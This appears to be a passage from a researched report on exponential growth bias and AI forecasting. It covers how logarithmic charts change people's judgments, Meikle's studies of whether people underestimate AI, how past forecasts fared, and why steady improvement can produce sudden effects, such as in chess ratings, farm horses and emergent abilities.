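Logarithmic charts make growth seem slower. In one of Ryan and Evers's studies, 265 people rated how fast COVID-19 was growing in several countries on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.3 with linear charts and 4.5 with logarithmic ones. The effect on attitudes was smaller. Ratings of how dangerous the virus was fell from 5.85 to 5.67, and support for strict government measures fell from 5.42 to 5.16.

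A larger study with 891 participants gave similar results, and people who saw logarithmic charts also planned less mask-wearing and social distancing. In the smaller study, the scale had made no difference to these plans. Ryan and Evers think the results differed because participants in the larger study were asked whether they would do more or less than they were already doing, while those in the smaller one were asked about their behaviour overall.

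Romano and colleagues found that people who saw the logarithmic chart were less worried about the health crisis, even though they predicted more deaths. The difference in worry was small, and without statistical adjustments it could fairly easily have been due to chance (p = 0.08). The logarithmic group also more strongly supported closing non-essential businesses, but wanted them to reopen sooner. Romano and colleagues suggest that the flatter line made the epidemic look close to its peak, so strict but short measures seemed sensible.

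The scale may not have changed people's policy preferences, because the two groups' preferences were almost identical before Romano and colleagues adjusted for other factors. Those factors included whether people understood the chart and how well they predicted deaths, and the scale strongly affected both. The few people who understood the logarithmic chart were probably unusual in other ways, such as being more numerate. Comparing them with the many who understood the linear chart can create differences that the scale didn't cause.

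In early April 2020, Sevi and colleagues showed some of 2,500 Canadians a linear chart of COVID-19 cases, some a logarithmic chart and some no chart, and found no effect on attitudes. All three groups expressed about the same support for the instruction to stay at home and gave similar answers about when they expected people to return to work. But 54% of respondents gave the stay-at-home instruction the highest possible support, which left little room for a more dramatic chart to raise it. Sevi and colleagues add that Canadians may have already made up their minds, or seen so many charts of both kinds that they learned nothing new from another one. The study didn't test whether people understood the charts, so its result doesn't contradict Romano and colleagues' findings on comprehension.

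A logarithmic axis can also make readers suspicious. In interviews for *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, 21 of 29 people, including some health professionals, found a logarithmic scale of personal risk confusing or unfair. One complained that "it's supposed to be a scale but it's not TO scale". These interviews were about risk rather than growth, but participants in Ryan and Evers's study also preferred linear charts of COVID-19 cases and considered them more informative.

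### Which scale suits which task?

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues argue that earlier studies seemed to conflict because people had to describe a chart in some and make predictions in others. The table breaks the tasks down further.

| Task | Linear scale | Logarithmic scale | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a value | 86% correct | 42% correct | Melnik-Leroy and colleagues |
| Comparing increases | 84% and 95% correct | 41% and 42% correct | Romano and colleagues; Melnik-Leroy and colleagues |
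| Judging growth rate | 60% matched a country to the right pattern | 96% did; no advantage in ranking countries by doubling time | Melnik-Leroy and colleagues; Ryan and Evers |
| Predicting less than one doubling ahead | Somewhat too high | Further too high | Romano and colleagues |
| Predicting several doublings ahead | Much too low | Closer, at least for slower growth | Hutzler and colleagues |
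| Forming an attitude | Growth seems faster and the threat slightly greater | Growth seems slower; effects on policy views are small or absent | Ryan and Evers; Sevi and colleagues |

The evidence is strongest for the first two rows, where the differences are very large and two independent research groups found almost the same pattern for comparing increases. The rows on prediction are less certain because the experiments also differed in how much explanation they included and how they measured errors.

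### What a short lesson can fix

After the first round of questions, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues gave their students two explanatory slides. In these, they told the logarithmic group that each main label was ten times the previous one and that the smaller marks were unevenly spaced, and encouraged the linear group to compare the size and timing of the outbreaks. The students then answered the same questions again, using charts with more labels and gridlines.

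Both groups improved after the lesson. On the logarithmic chart, the share who compared Spain's two increases correctly rose from 42% to 73% among language students and to 96% among computer scientists. On the linear chart, the share who matched the Czech Republic with Spain rose from 61% to 93%. But language students barely improved at reading a value from the logarithmic chart, from 50% to 58%, while computer scientists went from 35% to 89%. The computer scientists gained much more from the lesson, although mathematical training had made little difference to how well students read the charts beforehand.

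The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the explanation, because the second charts had better labels, the students already knew the questions, and no comparison group tried again without the explanation. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues acknowledge that the slides may have worked mainly by making students look more carefully.

Ryan and Evers showed some participants a Vox video about logarithmic charts, under two minutes long, and showed a comparison group a video of a painter explaining how to paint a nature scene. Participants who saw logarithmic charts still rated growth and danger lower than those who saw linear charts, but the Vox video narrowed the gap. Judging by the published coefficients, it roughly halved the gap in perceived growth. In an earlier version of their paper, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, they report that education also reduces the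 effects of the logarithmic scale without removing them.

### From epidemics to AI

None of these experiments used a chart of AI progress, so anything they imply about such charts is an inference.

Readers would probably have the same difficulty reading values on charts of AI progress, since it comes from the axis rather than the subject. On a chart of time horizons, a reader who treats the axis as linear would overestimate the time horizon of a model halfway between the 1-hour and 10-hour labels by about 70%. Unfamiliar units could make such errors harder to notice. Someone who misread a chart of COVID-19 deaths might have remembered the real number from the news, but few people know what a typical time horizon is.

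The findings on comparing increases are harder to apply to AI time horizons. In an epidemic, each death counts the same, so the week with more deaths had the larger increase. On a logarithmic chart of time horizons, the step from 1 to 2 minutes looks the same as the step from 5 to 10 hours. A reader would be wrong to conclude that AI gained the same number of minutes both times, but may be right to conclude that it made a similar amount of progress, because nobody has shown that capability grows in proportion to the horizon. A linear chart makes the minutes easier to compare but may give a less accurate impression of capability.

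For predictions, AI charts are more like the epidemics in Hutzler and colleagues' study than the single week in Romano and colleagues'. At doubling times between 3.6 and 7 months, time horizons double about two to three times a year, so a logarithmic chart should help people see what the current trend implies for next year. But Hutzler and colleagues knew how their invented epidemics would continue. Nobody knows how the AI trend will continue, and if it bends, even readers who extended the line accurately will have made a wrong prediction.

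AI charts also have fewer and more scattered points than the smooth daily curves in most of these experiments. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested how scatter affects predictions. Its 521 participants consistently underestimated exponential growth when the points were scattered, probably because they sometimes mistook the trend for a quadratic curve, which grows more slowly. They did much better with a clean curve, and a logarithmic scale also reduced the bias. Of these experiments, this one most closely matches a chart of AI models, and its results favour the logarithmic scale for prediction.

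Scattered points cause other problems on either scale. Dehaene's lecture slides, *La perception des graphiques* (2025), describe experiments in which people judged trends in scatterplots by eye. They tended to see a steeper line than a standard regression would fit. Up to four stray points among 18 also pulled their estimates, and warning people about these points reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. On an AI chart with a dozen or so models, one exceptional release could therefore strongly influence the trend a reader sees, unless the chart also shows a fitted line.

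Error bars are among the most important features of AI charts, but the experiments don't show how readers interpret them. None of the researchers tested whether readers take the shorter bars on a logarithmic axis as a sign of precision.

Logarithmic charts made the growth in COVID-19 cases seem slower, and they would probably do the same for AI progress. Many COVID-19 curves were flattening on the logarithmic scale, while AI trends have stayed straight or become steeper, so the effect might have depended on the flattening. Ryan and Evers tested this by comparing countries whose logarithmic curves were flattening with countries whose curves were still fairly straight, and the logarithmic scale made growth seem slower in both cases. It is harder to predict how this would change people's attitudes, because almost everyone wanted COVID-19 cases to stop rising, whereas faster AI progress might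 alarm one reader and please another.

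## Do people misjudge the speed of AI progress in particular?

Only a few experiments on exponential growth bias have asked about AI, and most of them come from one doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018). It reports six studies with people in the United States recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Meikle expected them to underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias and motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions one would prefer. Motivated reasoning might lead people to dismiss predictions of mass unemployment or of machines that outdo them.

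### What people knew and expected in 2017

In September 2017 Meikle asked 213 people to name the year in which computers or robots would be able to do each of 12 tasks, or had already done so. By his account, machines had already done four of them:

| Task | Year machines did it | Median answer | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a person at matching images | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
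| Beat a professional poker player | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

More than half of the participants placed each of these achievements in the future. They didn't know these had already happened, but that doesn't mean they misjudged growth. Someone who hadn't heard about the poker tournament would get that question wrong however well they understood compound interest. The answer to the cancer question also depends on how accurate a machine has to be to count as having succeeded.

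For another four tasks, success was a matter of judgement. The median forecast was 2025 for translations as good as a person's, and 2030 for music, news articles and computer programs. Going by METR's results, 2030 was a few years too late for programs, a modest error for a forecast made in 2017.

The results of Meikle's next study went against his hypothesis. He gave 388 people questions that other researchers had asked AI experts between 2009 and 2013. Some participants estimated when machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The rest estimated when a computer would pass a one-hour Turing test, meaning a human questioner couldn't tell its typed answers from a person's.

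| Median estimate | Laypeople | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that machines can do most jobs | 2040 | 2045 |
| 90% chance that machines can do most jobs | 2055 | 2075 |
| 50% chance of passing the Turing test | 2030 | 2040 |
| 90% chance of passing the Turing test | 2050 | 2075 |

The laypeople expected both milestones sooner than the experts did. Meikle notes that the experts may have been wrong, and that they answered at least four years before the laypeople did. Only 21 experts answered the Turing test question. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary people are especially slow to expect powerful AI. People can apparently be unaware of what machines do now and still expect them to do a great deal in 20 years.

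The study of growth itself was about a bank account, not AI. Meikle told 455 people that they had deposited $1 and asked them to guess, without calculating, what it would be worth after 20 and 40 years. Each person saw one of six growth rates. At 10% a year, 61% guessed too low for year 20 and 79% for year 40. At 50% a year, everyone guessed too low for year 40. The median guess was about $135, while the correct answer was about $11 million.

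Meikle concludes that people get less accurate as growth gets faster and the period gets longer. He measured errors in dollars, which rise almost automatically when the correct answer is larger, but his conclusion also holds when errors are measured as a share of the correct answer. The typical error for year 20 was about 55% of the correct answer at 10% growth and 99% at 50% growth.

Measures of AI progress grow far faster than savings. METR's long-run trend, a 3.6-fold increase each year, is close to the 250% growth (a 3.5-fold increase) in one of Meikle's conditions, where all but one of 72 participants guessed too low. But AI forecasts rarely extend such a trend for 20 years, and as Meikle points out, forecasters can use a calculator.

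### Do people reject conclusions they dislike?

Three of Meikle's studies tested motivated reasoning. In one, 802 people chose how many times more intelligent humans were than computers, or the reverse, and how fast computers were improving. Meikle then told them what their answers implied would be true in 50 years and asked whether they agreed. Someone who had said that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year learned that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Half the participants made the comparison with chimpanzees instead.

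On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among the 318 people who had chosen growth of at least 50% a year, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. Meikle takes the difference to mean that people resist the idea of machines surpassing humans. The difference is small, however, and every average was above the midpoint of 4, so participants leaned slightly towards accepting the conclusion.

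People who disagreed may also have had a good reason. Meikle asked how fast computers were improving but not how long they would keep improving at that rate, so a participant could accept the rate, do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree because they expected the growth to end sooner. If growth of 50% a year stopped after 20 years, the computers in the example would be about three times as intelligent as humans, rather than 600,000 times.

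The comparison with chimpanzees deals with part of this problem, because doubts about the next 50 years apply equally to humans and chimpanzees. But participants also chose the starting point, and many probably rated chimpanzees lower than humans. Computers then had less far to go in the chimpanzee version, which made the prediction easier to believe whether or not people disliked it.

In the next study, 639 people rated their agreement with four predictions in a neutral, positive or negative version. One neutral prediction was that all cars on the road would be self-driving by 2040. The positive version added that people could sleep, eat or watch films in them, and the negative version added that people would no longer be allowed to drive. Average agreement was 4.16 for the neutral predictions, 4.15 for the positive ones and 3.66 for the negative ones.

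The additions changed how likely the predictions were as well as how pleasant. Anyone in a self-driving car can nap, but banning human drivers requires a new law, so someone could reasonably expect the cars without expecting the ban. People also didn't accept the positive predictions more readily than the neutral ones, although Meikle had predicted that they would accept desirable outcomes and reject unwelcome ones.

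The last study, with 909 participants, combined the two biases. Meikle described computers as either helping people with their jobs or replacing them. In these descriptions, the number of jobs affected started at 50,000 of 125 million in the US in 2018, then rose by 50,000, by 10% or by 50% a year. Participants said whether they agreed that computers would help with, or replace people in, essentially all jobs by a given year.

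Participants agreed more with the helpful version (4.09) than with the harmful one (3.48). They also agreed slightly more when growth was slow, at 3.99 for the constant addition and 3.63 for 50% growth. But Meikle gave each rate a different deadline: 4516 for the constant addition, 2101 for 10% growth and 2055 for 50% growth. People may simply find it easier to believe that something will happen within 2,500 years than within 40. The 2055 deadline was also later than it needed to be, since at 50% a year the number would pass 125 million in 2038. Meikle had expected the growth bias to be worse for harmful outcomes, but found no significant evidence of this.

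Meikle and Bonner's *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), a short paper in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*, reported two further experiments with several hundred people in the United States and drew the same two conclusions as the dissertation. According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* (2024), participants rejected unwelcome consequences of fast progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. This closely resembles the chimpanzee study and leaves the same question open, because someone can predict a growth rate without believing it will last for decades.

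The university's announcement also shows how easily people get these numbers wrong. It quotes Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times comes to more than $184 billion, but the correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

To separate bias from reasonable doubt, researchers could ask people how fast AI is improving, how long they expect that to continue and what level it will reach. If the third answer fell far below what the first two implied, that would be exponential growth bias. To test for motivated reasoning, they would have to describe the same event to some people as welcome and to others as unwelcome, without adding new claims. Meikle's studies do neither, so although they make both biases plausible, they don't show how much either contributes to what people think about AI.

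### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts can be checked against what later happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a 2022 tournament underestimated how well language models would do on several benchmarks. This was especially true of the superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

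The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey that collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of results with forecasts from the panel, a survey of AI researchers and Todd himself. Benjamin Todd is a writer on AI who belongs to the panel.

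| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
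| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most, so the typical forecaster was even further off. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic. The largest miss was in mathematics, where the median date in the December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was 28 years too late. Todd had given the same event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the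 former head of Google, predicted the breakthrough in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

This is better evidence of underestimation than Meikle's studies, but the method has weaknesses. One is that Todd scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, which makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. By then, AI could already have passed a forecast that was too low, but nobody could yet say that it had fallen short of one that was too high. Todd's own revenue forecast, $225 billion by the end of the year, may turn out to be too high.

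The measures also overlap. Two are benchmarks in mathematics and programming, where AI companies have concentrated their training, and METR's tasks are mostly software too. A forecaster who underestimated progress in these areas would get several questions wrong at once. Most forecasters did better on broader effects, correctly expecting no large change in GDP or employment by now.

Another group of forecasters did much better with 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts from a survey with the results. The forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. The forecasts were also about right on a benchmark of AI research tasks and fairly close on two others. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they were 20 percentage points too low. So people can forecast fast progress fairly accurately, at least when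 they are looking only a year ahead.

Todd attributes the errors in the earlier forecasts partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether AI would stay on the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or return to the older, slower one. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the two. That turned out to be too cautious, but choosing a midpoint between two plausible trends isn't a failure to understand exponential growth.

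The other reason is closer to exponential growth bias. Todd hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. On the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses for the ECI, those steps measure 0.71 and 0.81 units, while a rise from 10% to 12% measures 0.20. A forecaster who treats equal percentage-point gains as equal progress will therefore expect too little from a model that has just begun to score. Todd reports making more accurate forecasts after correcting both mistakes at the end of 2025.

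### What people expect now

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. Both groups answered a month before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, which some people might count as a Nobel-level discovery.

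Staff and US workers also differed about their own jobs. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of their current work, but only 5% of US workers agreed. On average, staff expected AI to be able to cover 75% of working hours by then, while US workers expected 28%, according to a Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). When the researchers put each group's answers into an economic model, the median US growth rate for 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. Even the lower figure is about twice the usual rate, so the public also expects AI to advance.

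Exponential growth bias is an obvious possible explanation when two groups agree about the present but one expects far less of the future. However, Anthropic's staff and the public also differ in their experience of AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public said that it cut the time for some tasks to a quarter or less. The researchers attribute the gap in expectations mainly to such experience. People who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and its staff may have motives for believing in fast progress, so their answers can't be treated as correct when measuring the public's error.

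The surveys suggest that people don't simply reject unwelcome conclusions. Sacher and colleagues found that those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in both groups. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that US adults expected AI to bring economic growth but not jobs, based on an October poll of more than 7,300 people. Anthropic's Public Record survey also found Americans eager for AI's benefits and afraid of the disruption.

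Motivated reasoning may still affect how people see their own prospects. Meikle cites a 2018 Gallup poll in which most Americans thought AI would eliminate jobs, but not theirs. This may be wishful thinking, but most of them could also be right. If AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs, nine out of ten workers would be right to say that theirs was safe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports longer-range forecasts that the LEAP panel made in April and May, including forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree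 before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People who quote 2050 often leave out the assumption. When the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century is included, the experts' answers imply that AGI doesn't become more likely than not until the late 2050s.

The panel also predicted METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Its members estimated the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026 and the year a model would reach 8 hours. The last two columns of the table show when the horizon would reach 8 hours if it rose every year after 2026 by the same number of hours, or by the same factor, as each group expected during 2026.

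| Group | Horizon by end of 2026 | Year for 8 hours | Same number of hours | Same factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 2029 | 2027 |

The superforecasters gave the year in the fourth column, as someone who sees exponential growth as a straight line would. The experts and especially the public gave later years, so exponential growth bias can't be the whole explanation. They may have expected progress to slow down sharply, or given two inconsistent answers. These are group medians, so individual answers may also differ widely.

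The short-term forecasts were soon out of date. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. The panel has also raised its forecasts of AI's effect on society. On a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9, the average expert forecast for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

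### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasters have made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon. Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen within six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Todd considers those forecasts only slightly too optimistic, but 18 months is three times as long as predicted, which matters to anyone planning around the date.

The boldest predictions have done worse. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous website, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. These included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic head Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code. The site deliberately picks the loudest claims, so its record doesn't show how accurate company leaders' predictions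 are in general.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, has been more accurate than most forecasts. According to Todd, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described, so a year of the scenario takes 13 to 17 months. But it underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

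Even an accurate trend can lead to a bad forecast if people apply it to the wrong thing. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, describes an earlier model that used METR's time horizons to predict when a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. Naam disputes that step from tidy test tasks to a company's real work.

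Specialists can also be too optimistic where laypeople are not, as with self-driving cars. Meikle asked Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Russell answered 2025 or 2030, and said most experts were more optimistic. Meikle then asked 100 people online, whose median answer was 2055, and presented the gap as a sign that the public underestimates AI. But 2025 has passed, and people still do nearly all of the driving.

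## How can steady progress have sudden effects?

A car that drives itself well 99% of the time still needs a driver, so engineers can improve it for years without putting any taxi drivers out of work. One further improvement may then make the driver unnecessary. This effect really is sudden, but it can happen at a constant rate of improvement, so it doesn't by itself show that capability is accelerating.

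In AI, the idea is best known from *Horses*, a short December 2025 essay by Anthropic researcher Andy Jones. Conffab's *Horses* (2025) reproduces its central claim: "Progress in engines was steady. Equivalence to horses was sudden." Jones gives two historical examples, horses and chess, and one from work at Anthropic. Both historical changes were slower than the essay suggests.

### Overtaking a chess player

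Chess players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts how well one player will do against the other:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Here Ra and Rb are the ratings of players A and B, and P is A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

Suppose a chess program gains 50 points a year, the pace Jones gives, and starts 600 points behind a player whose rating never changes.

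| Year | Program's lead in points | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −600 | 3% |
| 4 | −400 | 9% |
| 8 | −200 | 24% |
| 12 | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 200 | 76% |
| 20 | 400 | 91% |
| 24 | 600 | 97% |

The program's score rises by 6 percentage points in the first four years and by 26 in the last four years before it catches up with its opponent. Someone who saw only the results would notice little change at first, even though the program gained the same number of rating points every year.

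Jones writes that a grandmaster who won 90% of games against computers was losing 90% of them a decade later. Under the Elo formula, an expected score of 90% requires a 382-point lead, so going from 90% to 10% takes a change of about 763 points. At 50 points a year, that would take just over 15 years. In ten years at that rate, the grandmaster's expected score would fall from 90% to 34%.

The historical record fits Jones's account a little better. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which played programs against one another on standard hardware. The top rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 3573 in 2020, or 54 points a year. AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years of normal progress, but it did find one equal to four years. This was in 2008, when the top rating rose by 303 points, partly because the association introduced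 faster computers along with a much stronger program.

By these ratings, a grandmaster rated 2500 would have scored 90% against the best program in 1990 and 10% in 2006. For a player at Garry Kasparov's peak rating of 2851, the same drop would have taken place between 1999 and 2008. A decade is therefore about right for the very best players, but only because progress was less steady than Jones says. The comparison is rough because the ratings come mainly from games between programs.

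People tend to remember matches rather than average scores, and match results change more abruptly as a player improves. IBM's Deep Blue, which ran on a purpose-built computer, beat Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, and AI Impacts dates superhuman chess programs from that match. If we ignore draws, a player who wins 40% of games has about a 15% chance of winning a 25-game match, and one who wins 60% has about an 85% chance. Going from 40% to 60% takes 141 rating points, which is less than three years of progress at Jones's pace. At the same pace, it would take about 12 years to raise the chance of winning a single game from 15% to 85%.

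### Horses and tractors

Jones writes that engines improved by 20% a decade for 200 years, a 38-fold improvement in total. For more than a century, this made no difference to horses. Then, according to Jones, 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

The census figures in USDA's *Livestock and Livestock Products* show a slower decline in the number of horses and mules on farms:

| Year | Horses and mules | Average yearly loss since the previous row | As a percentage |
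|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | | |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 0.6 million | 3% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 0.5 million | 3% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 0.6 million | 6% |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | 0.5 million | 9% |

The number of horses on American farms fell by 60% between 1930 and 1950, not 90%. It fell by nearly 90% between 1920 and 1959. The census counts only horses on farms, so it doesn't show what happened to all American horses, but farms are where tractors replaced them.

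Whether the decline in farm horses and mules looks sudden depends partly on the chart's scale. Farms lost about half a million animals a year throughout the decline, so it is close to a straight line on a linear chart but gets steeper on a logarithmic one. Jones is right that engines took a long time to have any effect, since the number of these animals on farms rose almost sixfold from 1840 to 1920.

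The decline in farm horses and mules took decades because farms switched to tractors at different times. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites a study in the South in which using tractors instead of mules cut the operating costs of some jobs by up to 50%. But a farmer with a small plot of cotton or tobacco usually couldn't afford a tractor. In 1954, 17% of American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. A single farm could have replaced its horses in one season, but the country took about 40 years.

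### Tasks with many steps

On a task with many steps, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing the whole task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, one mistake ruins it, and a mistake is equally likely at every step. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it completes the task 36% of the time, and at 99% it does so 82% of the time. Raising per-step reliability from 90% to 99% therefore turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

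It looks larger when described as a tenfold fall in mistakes. The next table shows what happens if a model's error rate halves at regular intervals.

| Errors per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 40% | Less than 0.01% |
| 20% | 1% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 2.5% | 60% |
| 1.25% | 78% |
| 0.6% | 88% |

After the first halving, the model still almost always fails. Three more halvings take it from 1% to 60%.

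Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps in a row that a model has a 50% chance of completing without error. It can complete about 14 steps at a 5% error rate, 69 at 1% and 693 at 0.1%. If the error rate fell by the same percentage each year, the length of tasks a model can do would therefore grow exponentially, which is one possible explanation for METR's trend.

Real tasks rarely fit these assumptions exactly. People and models can often notice a mistake and correct it. If a model that gets each step right 90% of the time corrects four out of five of its errors, its success rate rises to 98% per step, and from 12% to 67% over 20 steps. Mistakes also aren't spread evenly across tasks, as METR's repeated runs show.

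Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, describe what this mechanism would mean for workers if it dominated. AI would quickly go from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. They call this a "crashing wave" and contrast it with a "rising tide", in which AI slowly gets better at tasks of every length.

### All-or-nothing scores and "emergent abilities"

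A test can create the same kind of jump by giving no credit for an answer that is nearly right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a dispute about "emergent abilities" that centred on this effect. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities, such as reasoning in several steps and translating after seeing only a few examples, that appeared suddenly in language models above a certain size or amount of computing power. Smaller models did no better than chance, and larger ones did much better. Such jumps worried people because nobody could foresee them by testing smaller models.

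In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the models. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. As its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70% and then 90%, its score goes from 3% to 17% and then 59%. On a chart, the score curves sharply upward even though accuracy per digit rises in a straight line. Schaeffer and colleagues found that performance often improved smoothly and predictably on measures that give partial credit, such as the probability a model gives to each correct piece of text.

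Later work has accepted much of this argument but hasn't explained every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a reply by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On some tasks, models improved only once their loss fell below a certain level, even when performance was measured on a smooth scale. But models with the same loss don't always have the same abilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites a case in which two models predicted text equally well but performed very differently on other tasks when the material changed.

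*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) argues that a model either learns certain concepts or doesn't, so the jump is real for that model, but chance affects which models learn them. Imagine that 10% of training runs at one size produce an ability, 50% at the next size and 90% at the one after. The probability rises smoothly, but a company that trains only one model of each size will see the ability missing and then present, and may mistake the size at which it appeared for a fixed threshold. The evidence comes from toy models and from language models that the researchers partly reset and retrained, because training many large models from scratch would cost too much.

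*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in very small models. So scoring explains many of the early examples but probably not all, and researchers still disagree about what causes the rest.

Schaeffer and colleagues called these jumps a "mirage", a word that can mislead. Their argument was about whether jumps are predictable, and they didn't say that all-or-nothing scores are wrong. Some work is all-or-nothing. For example, a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person. Forecasters can use a smooth measure to see an ability coming, but the strict score shows when people can use it.

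Mathematical proofs are similar, since an argument with one unfixable gap proves nothing. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) reports that betting markets expected AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in 2035. A mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved it weeks later. The forecasters had no series of partial successes on that problem to extrapolate from.

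### When a tool becomes worth using

People start using a tool when it works better for them than going without it, so a small improvement can change their decision. Mertens and colleagues estimate that between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the best models' success rate rose from 60% to over 70% on text tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Suppose that checking the AI's work takes an hour and that a failed attempt means doing the whole task by hand. On average, using AI would then take 96 minutes at a 60% success rate and 87 minutes at 70%, compared with 90 minutes without it.

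In this example, a sensible worker goes from never using AI to always using it, yet saves only three minutes per task. Use can jump at the threshold, while the benefit grows gradually from zero. A chart of how many people use AI may therefore look much more dramatic than a chart of what they gain from it.

The threshold also depends heavily on how long the work takes to check. If checking takes 15 minutes, AI saves time once it succeeds more than 17% of the time. If nobody checks the work, as with many automated processes, the AI may have to be right almost every time. Price works the same way. A model that is good enough but too expensive can become worth using after a single price cut.

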